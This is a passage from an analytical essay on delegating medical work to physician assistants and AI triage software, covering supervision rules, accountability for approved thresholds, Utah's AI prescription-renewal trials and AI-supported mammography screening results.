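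DAUK's main objection, made by its co-chair Matt Kneale, is that nobody can know at triage which apparently minor complaint conceals a serious disease. This objection applies to almost any triage system. "Minor ailment" is a clinician's conclusion after an assessment, so it is a poor way to decide who should do the assessment. A protocol would be safer if it relied on facts that anyone can record, such as the patient's age, the main symptom and how long it has lasted.

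Taken strictly, though, the objection would rule out doctors too, since they also miss serious diseases that look minor, and no group of patients is entirely free of such diseases. The added risk of using a physician assistant depends on how many serious cases remain after triage and how many of those the assistant would miss but a doctor would catch. The NHS cannot easily find out, because it has no centrally accessible data on safety incidents by professional group. Leng recommended that it start collecting this data.

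Many doctors wanted a simpler remedy, a national scope of practice listing what physician assistants may do. Leng decided against it after hearing concerns that such a list would be unworkable and unenforceable, and that other health professions do not have one. The review instead proposes standard job descriptions for a physician assistant's first post, with more responsibilities after further training. DAUK fears that this kind of flexibility lets roles expand. It objects that, under the draft protocol, what a physician assistant may do depends partly on the local supervisor's confidence in them.

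### How close does the supervisor have to be?

"Supervised" can mean very different things. Medicare distinguishes three levels of supervision for diagnostic tests. Under general supervision, a doctor directs the work but doesn't have to be present. Under direct supervision, the doctor must be immediately available to help but doesn't have to be in the room. Under personal supervision, the doctor must be in the room throughout.

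The English dispute is partly about these levels. A GP who reviews the list of patients and stays in the building provides something like direct supervision. According to DAUK, the BMA's guidance for general practice asks for more, requiring a GP to supervise each patient's care as it is given. This matters because a supervisor who is merely available hears only about the patients who worry the physician assistant.

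Closer supervision takes time. The October draft would allow one supervisor to oversee up to three physician assistants. If each assistant saw 15 patients a day and the supervisor spent five minutes on each patient, the supervisor would need almost four hours. With six assistants, the same checks would fill the working day. The number of assistants per supervisor therefore limits how thorough supervision can be, so it makes little sense to cap that number without deciding what the supervisor should check.

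The draft would also let doctors still in specialist training provide day-to-day supervision. DAUK opposes this because it would add to these doctors' responsibilities and could displace their own training. Leng had already heard that many doctors did not feel competent to supervise other professions. Some trainees also found it difficult to sign prescriptions for patients they had not assessed. A more qualified person's signature adds little if they see only what the less qualified colleague chose to report.

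Some US states address this by requiring doctors to review cases that nobody referred to them. As of 2024, Missouri required nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and prescribe, to submit at least 10% of their charts to a collaborating physician every two weeks. The minimum was 20% for charts that involved a prescription for controlled drugs. Tennessee required supervising physicians to review at least 20% of a nurse practitioner's charts every 30 days. Either state may have changed its rule since. Some laboratories likewise recheck cervical smears that were first read as normal.

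A quota of this size catches few individual errors. Suppose a nurse practitioner writes 300 charts in a month and overlooks something serious in three of them. A physician who reads a random 10% has about a 27% chance of opening at least one of the three, and reading 20% raises that to about 49%. The physician must then notice the problem in a chart that contains only what the nurse thought worth recording. The odds are worse if the nurse picks the charts, because nurses can't deliberately include mistakes they haven't noticed. A quota is better for finding habits, such as regularly omitting the same test.

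Neither state's rule ties its percentage to a measured error rate, so we can't use the percentages to decide how much of a remainder an expert should read. The doctors who gave evidence to Leng reported that supervisors regularly catch potential safety incidents. Their testimony is a reason to value supervision, but it doesn't include a count of those incidents or show that reading every tenth chart would have caught them.

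Standing protocols reduce the need for a supervisor by settling some decisions in advance. For example, a doctor might approve written instructions for nurses to vaccinate any adult who meets certain criteria and has none of the listed allergies or illnesses. The nurses then don't have to call the doctor about each patient, and they refer anyone who doesn't qualify.

This departs from the five rights, which call for instructions specific to each patient. It works for vaccination because the task is always the same and the nurse can check for exclusions by asking the patient, but it works less well when the task is to notice something unexpected. Leng's protocols have to cover both kinds of task, since a physician assistant who follows the instructions for a sore throat must also recognise the rare patient whose sore throat is a symptom of something else.

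### Task, patient, person, supervision and a way back up

Although these rules differ, they all specify what the recipient is to do, which patients the recipient may deal with, who counts as competent, how someone more senior stays involved and how a case can return to that person.

| | US nursing guidelines | EMTALA screening | Draft English protocol, in general practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A specific activity that involves no nursing judgement | Determine whether there is an emergency | Assess a minor ailment |
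| Patient | Stable | Anyone who comes and asks for treatment | Sorted by triage as having a minor ailment |
| Person | Somebody whose competence at that task the employer has tested | Somebody whom the hospital has formally designated | A physician assistant in whom the supervisor has confidence |
| Supervision | A nurse monitors the task and follows up | Depends on hospital rules and state law | A GP reviews the list and stays on site |
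| Way back up | The assistant reports any change, and the nurse reassesses | Staff treat or transfer the patient, and can call in a specialist | The GP is available for prompt review |

When one safeguard is weak, the others need to be stronger. EMTALA covers every patient who arrives, so the examiner must be able to exercise judgement. The nursing guidelines allow delegation to someone much less qualified, but only when the patient is stable and the task requires no judgement. Lower-tier staff who review the cases an AI filter does not escalate often face the difficulties of both settings. Their cases are unassessed, as in an emergency department, and they may have no more training than a nursing assistant.

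Escalation also has to work when the senior person would rather not be disturbed. Under a CMS rule, an on-call specialist may send a representative, such as a nurse practitioner, to see an emergency patient if hospital policy permits. But if the treating doctor disagrees and asks for the specialist in person, the specialist must come, and both the specialist and the hospital may face penalties if the specialist refuses. A lower-tier reader would need similar power to send a conversation to the experts, whatever score the filter had given it.

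## Can a classifier delegate, and does the clinical comparison hold?

A nurse who asked an assistant to answer the tired patient's message would need to know how the patient was, what the assistant could do and how to step in if something went wrong. A filter would pass the message to the assistant based only on a score below its threshold. The assistant receives the same message either way, but the clinical rules on delegation depend on what the nurse does before and after handing it over.

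| Condition | A clinician who delegates | A filter | Can design repair the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the patient | Establishes that she is stable | Scores the text of her message | Partly. Software can ask her questions and consult her records |
| Know the recipient | Has reason to think the assistant is competent | Sends the message to whoever is on shift | Yes. The system can reserve the queue for staff who have passed a test |
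| Give instructions | Explains what to look for and when to report back | Attaches a label, or nothing | Yes. The software can show what it checked and what it could not check |
| Supervise | Stays available and follows up | Moves on to the next message | Yes. The assistant can have a way to send the message to a nurse, and a nurse can follow up |
| Answer for the choice | Can face questions from an employer, a regulator or a court | Cannot answer to anyone | No |

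A low score means that a message resembles harmless ones, whereas "stable" means that somebody has assessed the patient. If the software showed the assistant that it had no list of the patient's medicines, the assistant would at least know to ask about the tablets.

Letting lower-tier staff send cases back up is easy to build but can add a lot to the experts' workload. In the invented example, the remainder held about 979,000 conversations. If staff sent 5% of them to the experts, the experts' queue would more than triple, from about 21,000 to 70,000. A company that offers this option without hiring more experts may soon start discouraging staff from using it.

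The difference in the last row is one of kind, and it means a filter cannot delegate in the clinical sense. A filter has no licence to lose and no duty to the patient, and there is nobody to question about its choice. A court can ask a nurse why she thought the assistant could handle the message, and can find her reasons negligent. A language model can produce reasons on request, but they may not describe what led to the score, and the model faces no consequences if they are false.

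### The person who approves the threshold

That may not matter, because the software doesn't have to be what delegates. If a ward's rule sends every patient with a temperature above 38°C to a doctor, the person who approved the rule, not the thermometer, has delegated the other patients to the nurses. A threshold could work like a standing protocol, such as the one for vaccinations.

Mourão and Juliasse (2026) take a similar view in *Accountability for large language models in health care*. They see delegation as concerning the whole arrangement of model, workflow, human oversight and institutional controls, in which the model is not a moral agent. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) discuss the threshold at which software flags a language model's answer as unsupported. They call choosing that threshold "an accountability decision" as well as a technical one, and want a record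 of the justification.

If the approver is the real delegator, an organisation has to be able to name them. This may be difficult, because a product manager might propose a threshold and an engineer might later raise it to shorten the queue, without anyone clinically qualified approving either figure. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers often invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

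The approver must also be competent to do the expert tier's work. A doctor who approves a vaccination protocol, for example, could give the vaccine and recognise a reaction to it. An engineer can calculate how many messages score below 0.4, but deciding that those messages don't need a nurse's review requires knowing what a nurse would find in them.

Finally, the approver must know the measured miss rate of the remainder. In the invented example, approving the threshold meant accepting that 50 serious conversations in every million would not reach an expert. Someone who approves the threshold without an estimate of that number hasn't judged whether the risk is acceptable. A vendor's sensitivity measurement from elsewhere is not enough, because prevalence may differ among the clinic's own patients.

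### One signature for a million cases

A ward protocol covers far fewer people than a chatbot filter. Suppose a clinic vaccinates 2,000 people a year and its protocol fails one person in 20,000. The doctor who signed it would expect one failure in ten years, and would probably hear about it. At the same failure rate, if the chatbot company in the invented example handled a million conversations a day, its approver would be responsible for about 50 missed cases a day, or 18,000 a year, and might not hear about any of them.

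The doctor can also read the protocol and picture the people it excludes, such as anyone with a certain allergy, but nobody can picture the excluded cases from a threshold of 0.4. While one nurse may notice what another overlooks, a filter tends to repeat the same mistake wherever it runs. Updating the model can also change which cases it misses even if the threshold stays the same, and the original approval then no longer covers what the software does.

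These differences are serious, but they don't make the signature meaningless. Public health officials approve rules for millions of people they'll never meet, such as when they set the cut-off for a national screening test. They can defend such a rule if they have measured its errors and keep measuring them. An approver therefore needs stronger evidence when a rule covers more people, and approval should lapse when the model changes.

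When asked to account for a missed case, the approver can explain only why a certain rate of missed cases seemed acceptable, whereas a nurse can explain why she handed over that particular patient's message. A patient whose case was missed may reasonably want to know whether anyone could have caught it.

### A scope of practice for software

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that hospitals define an "automation scope of practice". A hospital would divide its work into tasks and assign each to a tier based on the clinical risk, how easily someone can check the output, how urgent the task is and how much it relies on a physician's judgement.

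| Tier | Examples | What the software may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, withholding urgent care | Offer information or options | A physician decides and formally attests to the decision |
| 1 | Drafting a note, summarising test results | Draft, extract or summarise | A clinician checks for errors and omissions |
| 2 | Suggesting possible diagnoses, flagging drug interactions | Suggest or flag | A clinician reviews the output independently before acting on it |
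| 3 | Scheduling follow-up, helping to prioritise stable outpatient referrals | Act within preset rules | Staff monitor the results afterwards and take over cases outside the rules |

Four triggers then determine whether a task needs more review:

- the harm would be severe if the software were wrong
- the resulting action would be urgent or hard to reverse
- the model is uncertain, its sources are weak, or a clinician disagrees with it
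- algorithmic bias could plausibly distort the decision

A reversible task with little uncertainty gets a brief check. At higher levels, the physician has to reason independently and attest to the result, and the most serious cases may get a second review. Because a physician can rarely detect bias from one case, the hospital would define the fourth trigger in advance. It might apply automatically to any patient unlike the patients the hospital used to validate the model.

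The decision not to escalate a message is hard to assign to a tier. Helping to prioritise stable referrals is a tier 3 task, and withholding urgent care is tier 0. Leaving a message in the remainder seems to be a tier 3 task, but if the sender is having a heart attack, the filter has in effect withheld urgent care. The right tier depends on how ill the patient is, which the filter is supposed to determine. Leng's exception for "minor ailments" had the same difficulty.

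The triggers work best when there is something to notice, such as missing data or a clinician who disagrees. If a message gets a confidently low score and nobody reads it, there may be nothing to trigger a review. Pan and colleagues require retrospective monitoring in tier 3, so somebody would have to look at such cases eventually. Their proposal is conceptual and has not yet been tested in a trial. They also warn that too many checks could slow urgent care and tire staff with alerts.

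### A charter with names in it

Mourão and Juliasse argue that a hospital must meet three conditions before it delegates work to a language model. The evidence for the model must be proportionate to the clinical stakes and come from the setting where the hospital will use it. Clinicians must have the time, authority and support to reject its output. Somebody must already be responsible for each foreseeable kind of failure. All three conditions are required, so a very accurate model does not make up for reviewers who have no time to review.

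They consider the evidence too thin for broad delegation. A systematic review they cite found 4,609 clinical studies of language models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

The hospital would use an accountability charter to record how it meets the conditions. Mourão and Juliasse illustrate this with an imaginary district hospital that wants a chatbot to triage adults by their symptoms. The charter excludes children, mental-health crises and any use of the chatbot in place of a clinician's assessment. Before launch, the hospital runs the chatbot in the background on local patients, without affecting their care, to measure how often it rates a problem as less serious than it is (under-triage).

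The charter then divides responsibility among three people. The vendor's clinical safety officer is responsible for the model's performance and must tell the hospital whenever the version changes, and the hospital must then validate the model again. The deputy medical director is responsible for approving the chatbot's intended use, its risk tier and the design of the oversight. The head of emergency services is responsible for real-time overrides and for reporting incidents.

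The hospital reviews the under-triage rate every month, broken down by age, sex and language. It must suspend the chatbot if the rate exceeds an agreed threshold in two consecutive reviews, or after a single "sentinel" event, a case serious enough to count as a warning by itself. The clinical lead has one working day to act once the hospital confirms a breach.

This deputy medical director is close to the approver that the standing-protocol argument requires, a named senior clinician with a measured rate of missed cases to work from. But the charter also requires a clinician to confirm every decision about urgency, so no case at this hospital goes unread. A clinic that closed low-scoring messages unread would need a separate audit to calculate its under-triage rate.

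The single-event rule would also be hard to apply at scale. With 50 missed cases in every million conversations, a company would have to suspend its chatbot as soon as anyone found a grave one, which would give the company a reason not to look for them. A limit on the rate of missed cases is more practical for a large system, as long as an independent auditor measures it.

### When the nurse only confirms

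A clinician's confirmation adds protection only if the clinician might have refused. Mourão and Juliasse therefore want hospitals to track how long reviewers take, how often they override the model and whether they drift towards agreeing with it almost every time.

Luo and Lu (2026), in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, argue that triage nurses, who once judged urgency themselves, now increasingly "confirm a decision the algorithm has already made". This reverses clinical delegation, in which the qualified person decides first and then hands over a limited task. The nurse has the licence and the duty that the software lacks, so her confirmation can make the decision look properly supervised even if she had no real opportunity to change it.

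The nurse may also know less about the patient than before. Luo and Lu cite interviews with Swedish nurses who had moved from telephone to text-based triage and said they had lost their "clinical ear", the ability to hear urgency in a caller's tone, breathing or hesitation. A nurse who reads the same typed words as the software is less likely to notice what it missed.

Luo and Lu want employers to guarantee nurses the right to override the software, have nurses lead regular audits of its accuracy, and track the outcomes as measures of nursing quality. They write that without explicit protection, a nurse who challenges a recommendation risks looking obstructive. They also propose a broader role, in which nurses explain the software's results to patients, respond to their fears and help them get appointments. This role could be valuable, but it would find missed cases only if nurses also talked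 to the patients the software marked as low risk.

Their article makes an argument but does not measure how often nurses confirm without thinking. Some of its accuracy figures are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. But better models don't determine who has the authority to disagree, and a nurse who almost never sees an error may find it harder to stay alert for one.

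### Utah's prescription trial

Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic use a chatbot to renew prescriptions, with doctors reviewing fewer renewals as the trial proceeds. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

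A patient who wants more blood-pressure tablets proves her identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If a renewal seems appropriate, the prescription goes to her pharmacy. If her case is complex or the information conflicts, a physician takes over. The software therefore decides which cases to escalate and handles the rest itself. It may not start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled drugs.

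Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% each month. Medical Economics (2026) instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each class of drug. Unlike a simple filter, this system also gives pharmacists and patients a way to escalate a case. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any time.

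The first batch is too small to rule out rare errors. If one in 250 patients received a dangerous renewal, there would be a 37% chance of finding none among the first 250 patients. The agreement includes the rate at which physicians agree with the software among its measures, but sets no minimum rate for starting the next stage.

The agreement also makes a prescriber's signature a weaker safeguard. Each renewal can carry a prescriber's name, but the state's licensing division promises not to discipline prescribers who only lend their name to a renewal and have no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue. A qualified person can therefore formally issue a prescription without judging the case or risking their licence.

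Doctronic's terms of service went further, stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the state proposed deleting that clause and exempting renewals from a cap on damages, which was the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because doses need adjusting and new drugs may interact with old ones. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that physicians were still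 reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first stage, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later stages.

The early results are reassuring but limited. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When physicians and the software disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the software as often as with each other.

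However, the physicians and the software can agree and both be wrong. The May memorandum lists information that a dispensing record may lack, including kidney tests, blood pressure, a recent pregnancy and another doctor's decision to stop the drug. If the reviewing physicians saw only what the software had collected, they could approve the same unsafe renewal it did.

The state nevertheless decided against requiring access to health records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or have a free video appointment, and ask those who declined why. It noted that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without full records, and that many people in Utah have no regular doctor whose records Doctronic could obtain. It also argued that the list of eligible drugs already left out those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum,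 the state asked for a blood test around the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on that list, and proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), physicians were still reviewing every refill in July, although Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. The trial had therefore produced no evidence by then about renewals issued without a doctor checking them first. ABC News also reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme. The state says medical specialists reviewed the plan before launch, but advising on a plan is different from having the authority to approve or stop it.

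Utah has since gone further. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a trial in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the software issues them. Later, a physician reviews only a weekly sample. The software can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance, which makes this trial the closest to a standing protocol.

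The wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than the wrong heart drug, which may justify the smaller first batch. But a first prescription also depends on recognising the condition, and Leng thought a doctor's training matters most in diagnosis. The approved plans limit which treatment a patient can receive, but they don't guarantee that the spots in her photograph are acne.

### Should the software hold a licence?

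In the Associated Press story that ABC News republished, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services formally. Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and sit exams for years.

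A licence certifies that its holder is competent, and a regulator can revoke it. Examinations are a poor way to certify software. Mourão and Juliasse cite a large benchmark of medical tasks showing that near-perfect scores on licensing-style examinations do not establish that a model is ready for clinical work. Gradually reducing supervision, as Utah plans to, is closer to how a young doctor earns independence. But the doctor remains the same person afterwards, while Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. A licence would have to apply to a particular version and set of tasks.

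Revoking a licence would hurt the company, not the software. It would let a state stop an unsafe service quickly and give the company a financial reason to prevent errors. But it would not provide a person who could explain a particular decision, so the law would still have to name a responsible person.

In the United States there is also a dispute over who could issue such a licence. States license medical professionals, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical technology. Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and that Nolla's software may count as a medical device that needs FDA review.

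Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, Utah's agreement with Doctronic functions much like a licence, and the state can end it at any time and for any reason.

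## What happened when medical services gave low-risk cases less review?

By July, Utah's prescription trial had not yet reached the stage where software issues renewals without a doctor checking them first. Breast cancer screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark are further ahead. They have used an AI score to identify low-risk scans and have one radiologist read them instead of two, and have published results for about 100,000 of these scans.

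European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, because one may see what the other misses. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. They assume a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, so the second reader works about 45 hours to find each extra cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so they have good reason to use second readers on the scans most likely to show cancer.

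### One reader or two

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the program Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the escalated scans, which were those that scored 10 (about 7% of the total), and one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists also read any scan the program failed to score.

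The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the scan without them.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the radiologists' findings in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

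| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity of screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly checked whether AI-supported screening led to over 20% more interval cancers. It passed narrowly, with 12% fewer interval cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be due to chance.

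The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Gommers and colleagues' figures match a sensitivity calculated by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues' results support the first explanation, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and there was no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. The next screening round should help show which explanation is right.

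MASAI also took away one reader from most scans while giving the remaining reader a score and, on some scans, marks. Nobody in the trial read alone without the software's help, so the benefit of that help may hide a loss from removing the second reader. A filter can increase the total number of cancers found while missing more of one kind. Invasive lobular cancer, which can look subtle on a mammogram, is a possible example. Radiologists found 31 such cancers in the AI group and 40 in the other group. That difference could also be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support the idea that lobular cancers tend to get low scores.

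### The low-risk scans went to experienced radiologists

MASAI used breast radiologists to read all scans, including those the AI did not escalate. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience. Only those with more than two years could read scans alone, which excluded one radiologist. That person could read the most suspicious scans with a colleague as a second reader, but not the least suspicious ones, which had only one reader.

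This is the opposite of a clinic giving its low-scoring messages to an assistant. This approach makes sense if the danger comes from being the last person to look at a case. Lång and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where readers are less experienced, and they expect the qualification for reading alone to need revision.

The Capital Region of Denmark adopted even stricter rules in November 2021. One of 19 senior full-time breast radiologists read each scan that Transpara scored as likely normal, and two radiologists read each of the others. If the single reader and the software disagreed, the scan went to a consensus discussion. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. Cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, the share of women recalled fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and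 radiologists did a third fewer readings.

Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something other than the software may have caused the improvement. The women screened with AI had waited a median of 993 days since their previous screening, compared with 845 days for the earlier group, so their cancers had more time to grow. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026) compares women who had waited about equally long. Among those screened after 2.33 to 2.66 years, detection still rose from 0.64% to 0.96%, so the longer wait doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. Detection also rose among women with shorter and longer waits, but those differences were not statistically significant.

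### What the readers found in low-scoring scans

Both programmes counted the cancers that radiologists found in low-scoring scans. PRAIM, a German study of a different AI program, Vara, also counted them, though two radiologists still read every scan in that study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) divides the German scans by whether at least one radiologist used Vara's viewer, which gives AI support. The MASAI rows cover the first 80,000 women in the trial.

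| Low-risk scans | Who read them | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, scores 1–7 | One radiologist | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| MASAI, scores 8–9 | One radiologist, with marks | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| Denmark, low risk | One senior radiologist | 53,438 | 14 | 3,817 |
| PRAIM, marked normal, AI viewer used | Two radiologists | 154,891 | 20 | 7,745 |
| PRAIM, marked normal, AI viewer not used | Two radiologists | 107,164 | 25 | 4,287 |

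At 50 scans an hour, a MASAI radiologist who read only scans with scores of 1 to 7 would have found one cancer about every 100 hours. One who read only scans with scores of 8 and 9 would have found one about every four hours. MASAI gave both groups a single reading, but nearly all the benefit of that reading came from the smaller group, the scans with scores of 8 and 9. Reading the lowest-scoring scans once took about twice as long per cancer found as the ordinary second reading of every scan.

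All 14 Danish cancers were either new or had changed since the previous scan. Vejborg points out that the radiologists had earlier images for comparison and the software did not. This is partly why they could catch its mistakes. A lower-tier reader who has only the images the filter had would lack that advantage, however well trained. Vara's software uses earlier images when they are available, and fewer cancers turned up among the scans it marked normal, but the two screening programmes also differ in their thresholds and in the women they screen.

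Patients sometimes provided information that the software lacked. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 women whom radiologists recalled from the single-reading group had reported a symptom, such as a lump, compared with only 11 of 416 recalls among women with scores of 10. A woman who mentions a lump can therefore get further tests even if the software rates her scan as low-risk, much as a patient in Utah can ask for a physician.

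Radiologists find only some of the cancers in a low-scoring group. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening, so 55% had scored lower or had no score. If the 55% share held for MASAI, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group came from scans that a single radiologist had passed. At the rate seen among the first 80,000 women, single readers would have found about 48 cancers in the whole trial. They would then have caught roughly half of the cancers present or soon to appear, the same recognition rate that the invented example assumed for its lower tier.

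Experienced radiologists did not necessarily overlook half of the cancers they could have seen, because a cancer may begin to grow after the scan or be invisible on it. According to Lång and colleagues, about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram when researchers looked back at it. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists sorted interval cancers into true negatives, false negatives and two intermediate groups with minimal signs. According to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång's team is now reviewing the MASAI interval cancers to find out which were visible in retrospect.

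A low score may also carry a different risk elsewhere. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, radiologists found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 scans that another program put in its low-risk category. That is three times the rate for scores of 1 to 7 in MASAI, though the estimate is rough. The risk associated with a high score also varied between patients. In the program's highest-risk category, radiologists found 136 cancers per 1,000 scans in the reference group but about 49 per 1,000 among women who had had breast surgery. A service that borrowed MASAI's threshold would therefore need to measure the cancer rate among the scans it did not escalate.

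### A second look when the reader disagrees

In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every scan, but they spent less time on the low-risk ones. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI system, Vara, marked 57% of the scans as normal in the radiologists' worklist. In the AI viewer, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan marked normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a normal mark nor an alert. Some of that difference would have existed without the AI because easy scans take less time to read. The researchers also could not measure reading times outside the viewer.

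If a radiologist passed a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, the viewer also highlighted the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. This happened with 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, which is an efficient use of radiologists' time.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those rejections probably spared healthy women further tests, but others may have missed cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to determine which rejections were correct.

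An alert of this kind can correct people's mistakes but not the filter's, because a case that the software rates as harmless triggers no alert. In the invented example, it could help with the 95 serious conversations that the experts overlooked but not with the 50 that the filter missed. It does suggest that a company whose reviewers dismiss flagged conversations could improve its review with little effort by asking again when a reviewer closes one with a very high score.

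Radiologists may look less carefully at a scan after seeing that the software rated it as normal. The last two rows of the table show that, among scans with that rating, readers found one cancer per 4,287 when neither radiologist used the AI viewer and one per 7,745 when at least one did. At the higher rate, readers would have found about 36 such cancers in the AI group instead of 20.

This gap could be due to chance because the numbers are small, and the groups were not equivalent. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the viewer. Some read all the normal-marked scans in it as a batch, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this only during the study and had to change their analysis. After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group overall, so any loss among the normal-marked scans was much smaller than the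 gain among the others.

A service could test whether the low-risk mark itself makes readers careless by hiding it on a random share of scans. Lång's team is doing something similar with the Swedish data by running the software on scans from the ordinary double-reading group, whose radiologists never saw a score, so it can compare how the two groups of radiologists handled low-risk scans.

### Software as the only reader

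If radiologists find so few cancers in low-scoring scans, a programme might stop reading them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that Vara marked normal. Screening in the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% less reading.

That comparison is with screening without AI. Compared with what the radiologists did in the AI group, the programme would have missed 20 cancers that they found, and those women would have received an all-clear from the AI alone. It would also have spared 1,885 women a recall that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. If both readers took the mean time of 39 seconds, they spent about 3,400 hours on these scans, or 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers. A programme that automated this work might catch more cancers overall if its radiologists used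 those hours well.

Before the Danish region introduced the software, researchers simulated several designs with scans of 114,421 women from 2014 and 2015. When AI replaced the radiologists completely and matched their sensitivity, false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. In a mixed design, the software alone read the lowest-risk scans and directly recalled women with extremely high scores, while two radiologists read everything in between. False alarms fell by a quarter, or more than 500 women, and sensitivity fell from 70.8% to 69.7%, or about 12 fewer cancers detected.

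Despite those results, the region kept a radiologist on every scan, and Vejborg stresses in the slides that a radiologist always makes the decision. The simulation could justify either choice, depending on how many healthy women one is willing to recall to find another cancer.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). The study used a paired design, comparing different ways of reading the same women's scans. It is good evidence about detection, but no women were cleared based on AI alone, so it is weaker evidence about a service that does this.

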